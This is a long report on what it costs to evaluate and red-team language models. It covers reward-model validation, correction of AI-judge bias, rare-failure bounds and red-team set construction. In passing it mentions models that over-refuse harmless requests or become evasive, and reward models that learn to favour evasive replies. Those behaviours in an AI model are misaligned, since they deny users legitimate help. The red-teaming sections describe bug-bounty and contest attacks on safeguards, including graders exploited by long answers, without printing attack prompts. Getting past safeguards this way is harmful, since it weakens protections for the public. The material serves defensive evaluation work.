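A score on held-out data is an unbiased estimate only if the developer's choices did not depend on those data. Suppose a team trains 20 reward models, all with a true accuracy of 75 per cent, and keeps the one that scores best on the same 800 pairs. If the models' errors are independent, its score will be about 3 points too high on average, purely by luck. With 7,200 pairs, the overestimate falls to about 1 point.

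Reusing a validation set inflates scores more when each new attempt builds on the results of the last. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 attributes, and all attributes and labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63 per cent on the held-out set and just as well on the training set, so comparing the two scores would not have exposed the problem.

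To check whether repeated use of the validation set has inflated its score, a developer can buy a second set of 800 pairs for another $1,040 and leave it unused until the end. If the model scores more than about 4 points higher on the working set than on the second set, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The second set works properly for only one such check.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a procedure, Thresholdout, for reusing a held-out set safely. It compares a candidate's training and held-out scores after adding random noise. If the scores are close, the analyst sees only the training score. If they are far apart, the analyst sees the held-out score with noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget of large gaps. In the simulation, which used looser settings than the proof requires, Thresholdout prevented the false result. The formal guarantee requires far more data.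 For 100 checks accurate to 3 points, with a budget of ten large gaps, the formula gives about 150 million held-out examples.

The paper's other method needs fewer labels. The developer learns only whether each candidate passed, and stops after a set number of failures. Over 20 checks with at most two failures, 211 sequences of answers could influence later choices, compared with about a million if any number could fail. Keeping all 20 checks accurate to within 3 points takes about 6,700 pairs by the paper's bounds, compared with 2,000 for a single check. These bounds are cruder than the formula that gave 800. Most small teams are better off with a sealed set.

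### Noticing overoptimization during training

Neither the reward model nor the held-out pairs change while the policy trains, so the reward model's accuracy on those pairs stays the same even if the policy learns to exploit the reward model. To detect overoptimization, the developer has to judge responses from the current policy.

The developer can still hold back the prompts. Suppose it sets aside 400 and saves the starting model's response to each. At every checkpoint, the current policy answers the same prompts, and an annotator picks the better response in each pair. If the policy wins 60 per cent of the time, the margin of error is just under 5 percentage points. Each check costs $520 with human labels, so ten cost $5,200, or about a tenth of a small team's budget. With careful AI labels, the ten checks cost $104.

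With 400 prompts, the win rate has to drop by about 7 points between two checkpoints to be clearly distinguishable from chance, or somewhat less if the same prompts tend to be hard for both checkpoints. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If each of ten independent checks has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40 per cent. A single bad result is therefore a reason to label more responses from that checkpoint before abandoning the run.

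A small team could run the AI judge at every checkpoint and pay people to judge three checkpoints, one early, one near the apparent peak and one at the end. That would cost about $1,660. The AI judge should be a different model from the one that labelled the training pairs, since the same model would share the biases in those labels.

Anthropic's method of training a second reward model on half the preference data avoids new labels during the run. In the standard example, it costs about $3 in compute and incurs the 3 per cent loss from halving the training set. But the two reward models may share errors that people would catch. Testing best-of-n at many values of n takes more computation; Coste and colleagues used about 700 A100-hours.

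### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

AI labels are cheap enough for frequent checks, but their average includes the AI judge's bias. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a judge that agrees with people on 85 per cent of responses can misstate a failure rate by 15 percentage points if all its mistakes go in the same direction.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure the bias and remove it:

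estimate = average AI label on the large set + average of (human label − AI label) on the small set

Suppose an AI judge reads 10,000 responses and flags 13 per cent as manipulative. People and the judge then each label another 500. The judge flags 60 of these, people flag 45, and both flag 40 of the same responses. The judge therefore overstates the rate by 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 10 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 9 per cent, with a margin of error of 2.5 points.

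A refinement called power tuning gives the AI labels less weight when they predict human labels poorly. The best weight in this example is 0.62, which gives an estimate of 9.6 per cent with a margin of 1.7 percentage points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 1,060 labels. Judging a single response takes roughly half as long as comparing two, so at 65 cents per human label, the correction saves about $360 and costs about $5 in AI labels.

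The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between human and AI labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning it. To match the precision of n* human labels, a study with N AI labels needs n human ones, where

N / n* = 1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − ρ²)

With ρ² at 0.70, 65 human labels and 2,000 AI labels match 200 human labels. Adding more AI labels hardly helps, because the minimum number of human labels is n*(1 − ρ²), where n* is the number being matched. Here that minimum is 60. With ρ² at 0.1, matching 100 human labels still takes 92 human labels and 400 AI labels.

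*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the correction when ρ² is at least 0.4, and advises against using a judge at all when ρ² is below 0.2. If the labels split evenly between two answers, a ρ² of 0.4 means the judge agrees with people about 82 per cent of the time. The paper also sets a minimum of 15 human labels.

Many judges fall short of that on ordinary preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68 per cent of pairs from Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. If the labels are evenly split, ρ² is about 0.13, so even unlimited AI labels would save at most 13 per cent of the human ones. The best AI labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2* were accurate enough to save up to 46 per cent of human labels on subjective pairs and 74 per cent on objective ones.

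Dorner and colleagues also proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no correction of this kind can save more than half the human labels. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This limit matters most to a frontier laboratory, which may have no judge stronger than its newest model, whereas a small team fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model can easily rent a stronger judge.

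The developer should choose the responses for human labelling at random, or by a rule fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume that earlier results do not affect which items people label next.

### Showing that a failure is rare

If a model fails with probability p on each response, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

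n ≈ ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

Under the rule of three, if n responses contain no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The table gives the cost of this check for 1,000-token responses.

| Rate to rule out | Responses needed, no failures | Human judgements | One AI vote each | 32 AI votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $195 | $0.16 | $5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $1,950 | $1.60 | $50 |
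| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $19,500 | $16 | $500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $195,000 | $160 | $5,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $1.95 million | $1,600 | $50,000 |

AI judgements used to cost far more. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4. At that price, the 30,000 would have cost $1,200.

A small team that spends a tenth of its budget on human judgements can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 2,600. Spending the entire budget would lower that limit to about 1 in 26,000, so a model that passed could still fail about 38 times in a million responses.

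A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the 1-in-10,000 target, has only a 37 per cent chance of producing 30,000 responses without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000. If one response fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 47,000 responses to make the same claim.

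The result also applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample, so testing on ordinary prompts provides little evidence of how the model handles adversarial ones. Thirty responses to each of 1,000 prompts are also not equivalent to 30,000 independent trials.

The AI columns in the table assume a judge that makes no mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for an imperfect one. People label a small set, which gives estimates of the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good responses it flags by mistake. If the developer wants to show that the failure rate is below α, the judge's flagging rate has to fall below

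FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

by enough to allow for sampling error in all three estimates. In one of their settings, with α at 25 per cent, they used 100 human labels and 10,000 AI labels.

This method becomes impractical when failures are rare. Suppose the judge catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good responses. For a target of 1 failure in 10,000 responses, the threshold is a flag rate of 1.0089 per cent, while a model that never fails would still have 1 per cent of its responses flagged. Telling these rates apart requires a very precise estimate of the judge's false positive rate. By the formula in Feng and colleagues, giving a model that never fails even a 50 per cent chance of passing would take more than 3 million human labels, at a cost of $2.2 million.

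It is much cheaper to have people check the responses the judge flags. With the same judge, a developer would need about 33,300 responses to make up for the failures it misses. Generating and judging them costs about $24, and having people check the roughly 333 false alarms costs $216. Testing for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 in the same way costs about $2,400, which a small team can easily afford.

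The claim that the judge catches 90 per cent of failures is the weak point. By the rule of three, a judge that catches all of 30 known failures probably misses no more than a tenth of similar ones. But this estimate applies to the policy only if the known failures resemble those it would produce. A kind of harm that the judge doesn't flag could be common and still never reach a human reviewer. If people also read a few hundred randomly chosen unflagged responses, they would find that harm only if it were fairly common.

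### Forecasting rare failures from smaller samples

Collecting only one response per prompt misses useful information. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most probable response to each. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

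In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these small probabilities to predict failures at a larger scale. They estimated the failure probability p of each of 100 to 1,000 queries and took the ten highest. They then fitted a straight line between −log(−log p) and the logarithm of the fraction of queries with a failure probability at least that high. Extending the line predicts the highest failure probability in a larger sample.

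For example, suppose the worst query in 100 fails once in 10,000 responses, and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 1,000 responses. This tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by 0.75, where p is the failure rate. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst query in 100,000 would fail about 2 per cent of the time.

In most of their tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, which implies that the forecasts outside that range missed by a factor of thousands on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below 0.02. In a smaller, more realistic test that sampled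 whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of 1.5.

The method is affordable. In the standard example, drawing 100 responses to each of 1,000 queries and judging each response once would cost about $75. However, Jones and colleagues assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption is least safe in the cases with the worst consequences, because attackers adapt to a model.

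Angell and colleagues reduce the sampling needed for each query. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose 50 of 500 responses are harmful, and the original model was a thousand times less likely to produce each of them. Each harmful response then counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated rate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. This method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

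The estimate can go wrong if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that when such responses do appear, they receive very large weights, which can make the estimate very unstable. A sample that contains none of them will give an estimate that is too low. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift sampling effort towards partial responses that look likely to end in a failure.

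These methods need access to a model's probabilities or activations, so they suit small teams that fine-tune open-weight models. They are better for finding dangerous prompts than for certifying that a model is safe. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings could change a query's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one wording provides little assurance about another.

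### Expert-built and synthetic test sets

Some tests need experts to write the tasks as well as judge the answers. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* that it cost at least $500,000. They multiplied the 1,320 tasks by five reviews per task, 109 minutes per review and the average wage in each occupation, which gave $566,296, or $429 per task.

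They report low to medium confidence in the figure. The 109 minutes is how long experts took to review a model's output, not a draft task. The total also leaves out the time spent writing and editing the tasks, so the true total was probably higher.

The paper's alternative, a set of at least 50 synthetic prompts for each of 43 occupations, cost less than $1,000, or under 47 cents a prompt. One language model wrote requests in the role of a worker asking for help, and another checked that each request was realistic and answerable. Model rankings on the synthetic prompts had an average correlation of 0.67 with those on GDPval.

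The cheaper set lacks much of what makes the expert set valuable. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval is better at testing tool use, web search and work over several turns, and that its tasks require finished products such as a legal brief, where theirs might require legal research. An AI judge produces their scores by comparing each response with one from a reference model. A developer can use these scores to choose between candidates, but not to tell what share of responses an expert would accept.

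## Building a red-team set and keeping it current

Testing a model against deliberate attacks requires a separate red-team set. Under the assumptions below, 2,000 attacks covering general harms cost about $12,000 to collect and judge, which a small team can afford. Keeping the set useful through four model changes costs about another $12,000. Sets for fields such as biology are much more expensive because only experts can judge the model's answers.

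### Choosing the harms

The developer first lists what the model should not do and writes instructions for the testers. This work might take 40 hours of staff time, or $2,400 at $60 an hour, and it largely determines what the testers can find. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic exercise that left the instructions open to encourage creativity. None of its 38,961 attacks asked for harmful code, even though the models' training data included code.

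The wording of red-teaming instructions matters as well as the scope. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) turned five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave each to the same attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Very broad and very specific descriptions of a harm led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between, and instructions that defined the harm led to fewer than instructions that didn't. Human testers may react differently, but a developer that rewrites its instructions between two exercises can't tell whether a change in the success rate came from the model or the wording.

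The list should cover permitted requests too. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on synthetic examples based on written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives chemistry examples in which the rules forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of school chemistry.

### Recruiting people and writing attacks

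Crowdworkers are the cheapest testers. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of theirs $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or less than $2 per conversation. At every turn the tester saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, so the same payment also covered preference pairs for training a reward model.

Strong safeguards need more skilled testers. To test the first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic took 800 applications through HackerOne, a bug-bounty company, and invited 405 people. It offered them up to $15,000 for finding a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Total payments came to about $20 an hour, with a range of $13 to $29 because the hours are uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar programme to test the successor system, with bounties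 of up to $35,000.

Public competitions produce far more attempts per dollar. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that Gray Swan, a security company, held with the UK AI Security Institute. Participants tried to make 22 models break the rules in 44 simulated jobs. The prize money came to about 10 cents an attempt.

| Programme | People | Effort | Payments to testers | Result |
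|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 conversations | $58,000–74,000, estimated from the rates per task | Testers rated about 35% successful |
| Sharma and colleagues | About 183 active | About 4,720 hours | $95,000 | 113 reports, none with answers to all ten questions |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 | Over 62,000 successes |
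| Cunningham and colleagues, final system | Not stated | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | Total not stated | One serious failure |

These payments exclude staff, platform fees and the compute for running the models. Even without these expenses, the $95,000 programme would cost nearly twice a small team's whole budget, but only a few per cent of a mid-size developer's.

Skilled testers may also be getting harder to find. Gray Swan's chief executive says in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that fewer people are now both able and willing to test frontier models, because attacking an AI agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The company's October 2026 contest offered $300,000.

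### Judging the responses

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the conversations. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 when they used a five-point scale and included the original tester's rating, and 0.55 when they used a yes-or-no rating and counted only the three reviewers. If 35 per cent of attacks succeed, a kappa of 0.55 means that two reviewers agree about 80 per cent of the time.

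When judges disagree this often, it is a sign of a bad set, or at least of vague criteria. A developer can check for this by having three people judge 100 responses before it pays for the rest. At 65 cents a judgement, the trial costs $195. Three judgements for every attack cost $1.95 per attack, about as much as writing it.

Specialist subjects are much more expensive to test. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their testers knew enough to judge answers about weapons or drugs. If an expert charges $60 an hour and takes half an hour to check a technical answer, having two experts check each of 500 answers costs $30,000, or 60 per cent of a small team's budget.

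Anthropic used a language model to grade most of this material. The grader compared each answer with a list of points that commonly appeared in answers from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading. A long answer, for example, could match many points on the list without being very useful to an attacker. The grader also did not reliably separate harmless background knowledge from practical help, which is the job an expert would do.

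### Removing duplicates and splitting the set

Testers paid per task have a reason to repeat themselves. Some of the 2022 crowdworkers reused one sentence with different words filled in, and about 50 people wrote some 80 per cent of the attacks. Near-duplicates make a set look more informative than it is. If 2,000 prompts come in groups of 20 variants, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the set contains about as much information as 190 independent prompts, by the formula used earlier for correlated reward models.

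A program can remove exact copies at almost no cost. To find near-copies, the developer can compare embeddings. Computing these with an 8-billion-parameter model costs less than a dollar for 40,000 attacks of 1,000 tokens each. People still have to decide what counts as the same attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one participant in a later Gray Swan contest submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios. These attacks showed how widely one weakness applied, but a developer counting distinct weaknesses should count them once.

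A random split into training and test sets would put variants by the same prolific tester in both, and a model could then pass the test by recognizing them. Splitting by author or type of attack is safer. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose work was not in the training data. Sharma and colleagues built a test set of 5,681 attacks from forms absent from training, after discarding prompts that failed even against a model without safeguards.

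### False refusals and computing overhead

A model that refuses everything will pass a test made up only of harmful requests. Ganguli and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in the models that were hardest to break, which used best-of-16 sampling and tended to be harmless by being evasive. A red-team set should therefore include harmless requests on neighbouring subjects. If the model that scores best also refuses many of those, the set is rewarding excessive refusal.

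The prototype that withstood Anthropic's 183 testers refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a working service. Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version to guard against chemical weapons misuse. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. The system blocked 95 per cent of the held-out attacks with it and 14 per cent without it. The testers never attacked this version, so the evidence for its strength comes only from automated tests.

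Measuring false refusals is cheap. If the true rate is about 0.5 per cent, estimating it to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 4,800 harmless prompts, and an AI judge can check the responses for less than $3.

Cunningham and colleagues cut the overhead by screening all traffic with a probe that reuses activations the chatbot has already computed. Only about 5.5 per cent of exchanges go on to a larger classifier. The final system refused 0.05 per cent of traffic. It used about a fortieth of the compute of an intermediate version that ran a full classifier on every exchange, and 3.5 per cent of the compute of Anthropic's own version of the earlier design. If that earlier design added 23.7 per cent to running costs, the new one would add less than 1 per cent. For a service that spends $10,000 a month on inference, the added cost would fall from $2,370 a month to about $80. This works only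 if the developer hosts the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave the classifiers out.

### The cost of each failure found

As safeguards improve, each failure takes longer to find. Cunningham and colleagues counted a failure as serious when a single method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, and each answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. Testers spent an average of 32 seconds per attempt on the final system, so at $20 an hour each attempt costs 17.5 cents. The last column applies this price to all four systems.

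| System | Relative compute | Attempts | Serious failures | Testers' time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | $9,400 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | $19,800 |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | $20,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | $34,700 |

The last figure is based on a single failure. Even if the final system were no harder to break than the earlier design, testers would find at most one failure in that many attempts about one time in seven. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight test questions before testing the last two systems. The results are better evidence of a rising cost per failure than of the exact amounts.

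For a developer's own set, the cost can be worked out from four quantities. Let a be the cost of an attempt, q the share of attempts that succeed, h the cost of having a person confirm a success, and u the share of successes that reveal something new. Then

cost per distinct failure = (a/q + h) / u

In the example below, confirming a success costs 65 cents. A human attempt costs 17.5 cents, and a quarter of human successes are new. An automated attempt costs 1.65 cents. One cent covers generation and AI judging, and the rest pays people to dismiss false alarms, because the AI judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of responses. Only a tenth of automated successes are new, because automated attacks are more repetitive. All these values are assumptions except the price of a human attempt, which comes from the estimate above.

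| Attempts that succeed | Human testers | Automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | $11 | $8 |
| 0.5% | $143 | $40 |
| 0.01% | $7,000 | $1,660 |

The first success rate, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is the highest that Dziemian and colleagues measured among 13 models, and the second, for Claude Opus 4.5, is the lowest. Automation saves little when attacks often succeed, because most of the money is spent on confirming successful attacks and identifying duplicates. When attacks rarely succeed, automation cuts the cost by about three-quarters if the automated attacker succeeds as often as people do.

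Published estimates for current models vary even more. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates that finding a reliable way past the safeguards costs less than $300 for two leading models and more than $14,000 for two others.

### What automation leaves to people

*AutoRISE* (2026) reports that two automated red-teaming runs cost $116 together, and *AgenticRed* (2026) puts a single run at $500 to $1,000. A small team can afford many runs at those prices.

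Frontier laboratories can put much more compute into red-teaming. OpenAI trained an automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, with about as much compute as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that the red-teamer found working attacks in more scenarios than human testers had. OpenAI used it and its predecessors in training a series of production models, so the compute also produced training data.

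People still have to decide which harms to test for. GPT-Red's training gave it a goal for each attack, such as extracting private data, and its success shows it can find new ways to reach a given goal. A harm nobody has listed can go untested no matter how many attacks the system makes. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers sort attacks into 20 categories, "other" was a common choice, which suggests even a long list of harms misses some.

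Judging the results also still requires people. More than half of AutoRISE's spending went on AI judges, whose verdicts need to be checked against human ones. In biology, an automated attacker may get a confident answer that is wrong, or a correct one that is already in textbooks. Neither is a serious failure, but it takes an expert to distinguish them from one. Automation lowers the price of each attempt, but each expert opinion still costs $30.

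### Why the cost recurs

When a developer changes models, the old judgements become obsolete because they describe responses that the new model may not give. Running the old prompts again takes few resources, but it tests only known attacks. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models in their contest. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. A developer that collects attacks on a weak model may therefore have to build a new collection after moving to a stronger one. Attacks that work on a strong model should stay useful for longer.

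Replayed attacks can also exaggerate progress. The same set succeeded 45 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may be safer, but testers had developed the attacks against older models and had no chance to adapt them. They would need new attacks to measure how much of the improvement is real.

Training on a red-team set makes this problem worse. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to the attacks in a limited dataset and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The model's score on the set rises, but its resistance to new attacks may barely change. Cunningham and colleagues advise regular human testing alongside synthetic tests. Gray Swan planned to repeat its contest every quarter, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

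A small team can manage a modest version of this cycle for general harms:

| Step | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choose harms and write instructions | 40 staff hours at $60 | $2,400 |
| Recruit and train testers | 20 people, two paid hours each at $20 | $800 |
| Write attacks | 2,000 at $2 | $4,000 |
| Judge responses | Three judgements each at 65 cents | $3,900 |
| Remove duplicates and split the set | Eight staff hours | $480 |
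| **First version** | | **$11,580** |
| Each refresh | 500 new attacks with judgements, an AI judge for the old prompts with 400 human checks, and ten staff hours | $2,870 |

Four refreshes cost about $11,500. A team that changes its model once a year would pay a quarter of that, while one that releases a new version every month would spend $34,000 a year on refreshes alone.

Developers could save money by pooling their attacks, but the most useful sets are also the most dangerous to publish. Anthropic released its 2022 collection after deciding that its benefit to researchers outweighed the risk that someone would use it to train a more harmful model. Organizers have since become more cautious. Gray Swan kept the 4,700 attacks selected from its 2025 contest for a private leaderboard, to prevent misuse and overfitting. From the later contest it published 95 successful attacks, none of which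 worked on a closed model. It gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full data only to the British and American government AI institutes. A small team without access to the private data has to collect its own up-to-date attacks or rely on the older, weaker ones that are public.

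## Using public data, reward models and test sets instead of buying them

A small team can download most of what it would otherwise have to buy: preference pairs, trained reward models, safety classifiers, attack prompts and testing software. Building the best public reward models from scratch would cost around three times the team's whole budget. But a downloaded reward model can do well on public tests and still fail to improve the policy, and checking whether it suits the policy costs about $2,200.

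### Preference data

HelpSteer3-Preference is the best free source of human labels, and its CC-BY-4.0 licence allows commercial use with credit. Most other large datasets have AI labels. For example, GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o judged the pairs in the mixture used to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model.

There are also newer releases. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The site had collected over 250,000 votes by February 2026, mostly on conversations in French. *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026), a report on a Swiss family of open models, says that the developers release their own preference pairs under open licences.

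The last column below gives the estimated cost of buying the labels today. The range for AI labels covers one to 32 votes per pair. The figures for human labels are based on assumed prices of $1 a judgement for HelpSteer3 and $1.30 a vote for compar:IA.

| Dataset | Released | Size | Judged by | Licence | Price of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | About 61,000 pairs in its usual form | GPT-4 | MIT, but OpenAI's terms may limit commercial use | $50–1,600 |
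| Tülu 3 8B mixture | November 2024 | About 270,000 pairs | GPT-4o | ODC-By, plus the terms of the models involved | $220–7,000 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | 40,476 pairs | Three to five people per pair | CC-BY-4.0 | $121,000–202,000 |
| compar:IA | Since October 2024 | Over 250,000 votes | Unpaid visitors | Etalab 2.0, with limits on training | $325,000 |

The AI-labelled sets are large, but using them saves a few thousand dollars at most, because a team could now relabel them for that much. Each human-labelled set would cost more than a small team's entire budget.

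Size is also a poor guide to quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained a reward model on each of about 40 popular public datasets and averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks. The models trained on UltraFeedback, the Tülu 3 mixture and HelpSteer3 all scored between 68 and 69. A model trained on all the sets combined scored 68.9, slightly below the best single set. Human labels don't guarantee quality either. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used human-labeled dataset did much worse than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted the subject matter.

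Public data is weakest on safety. Wang and colleagues filtered potentially unsafe prompts and responses out of HelpSteer3, so it can teach a reward model little about harmful requests. The harmlessness and red-team part of Anthropic's 2022 data covers such requests, but it came last in the Skywork comparison, with an average score of 44.8. A reward model trained on it picked the response people preferred only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, probably because it learned to favour evasive replies, which are poor answers to ordinary questions.

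Combining data sources can improve a reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models trained on the Tülu 3 mixture, on 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork collection, and on both. A model built on Tülu 3 was 81 per cent accurate on safety questions when trained on the Tülu pairs alone and 90 per cent accurate when trained on both sets.

### Reward models

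Skywork-Reward-V2, released in July 2025, is a family of eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the previous best open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. The developers gathered 40 million public pairs, checked them using people, language models and other reward models, and kept about 26 million.

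We estimate that repeating this would cost roughly $125,000 to $175,000, excluding the cost of creating the original pairs. At 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for nine months, the annotators produced roughly 78,000 to 117,000 labels, which would cost $101,000 to $152,000 at $1.30 each. One AI vote on each of the 26 million pairs would add $21,000. Training an 8-billion-parameter model once on those pairs would take about 1,700 GPU-hours, or $3,500.

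Skywork's own annotators cost less than this, so its actual total cost may have been lower. With 32 AI votes per pair, the AI labels alone would cost $676,000.

### Guard models, attack sets and auditing tools

A guard model is a classifier that reads prompts, responses or both and flags harmful content. WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) and Qwen3Guard (Alibaba, 2025) are free under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Meta releases Llama Guard 4 (2025) under its own, more restrictive licence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), also under Apache 2.0, takes the developer's written rules as part of its input, so a team can change the rules without retraining the model.

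Having people label 50,000 responses to train a new guard would cost $32,500. Running an existing 8-billion-parameter guard on the million responses in the standard example would cost about $22, and running the smallest Qwen3Guard would cost under $2. The main risk is that a guard may miss harms its maker didn't include. A team that uses the same guard to filter its training data and to grade its red-team results won't notice those harms at either stage.

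The largest older collection of attacks is Anthropic's 2022 set of 38,961. Writing and judging that many would cost about $154,000 at the prices used for the small team's red-team set, but the testers wrote these attacks for models that are now obsolete. HarmBench (2024) lists 510 harmful behaviours that automated attacks can try to elicit. XSTest (2023) includes 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, which are useful for measuring false refusals.

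Free auditing software includes Inspect (2024), the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running and recording tests, and Anthropic's Petri (2025). Petri uses one language model to hold long simulated conversations with the model under test and another to score the transcripts. The team still pays for the model calls and for people to read flagged transcripts. *RewardUQ* comes with a free Python package for testing reward models.

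### When a high-scoring reward model trains badly

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In most areas, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict how useful a reward model is. The scores did predict usefulness in best-of-16 sampling, where they had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven other tests across 113 reward models. For reinforcement learning, the researchers trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter supervised fine-tuned model with 17 different reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, most of them with checkable answers. The table shows four of the reward models.

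| Reward model built on | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

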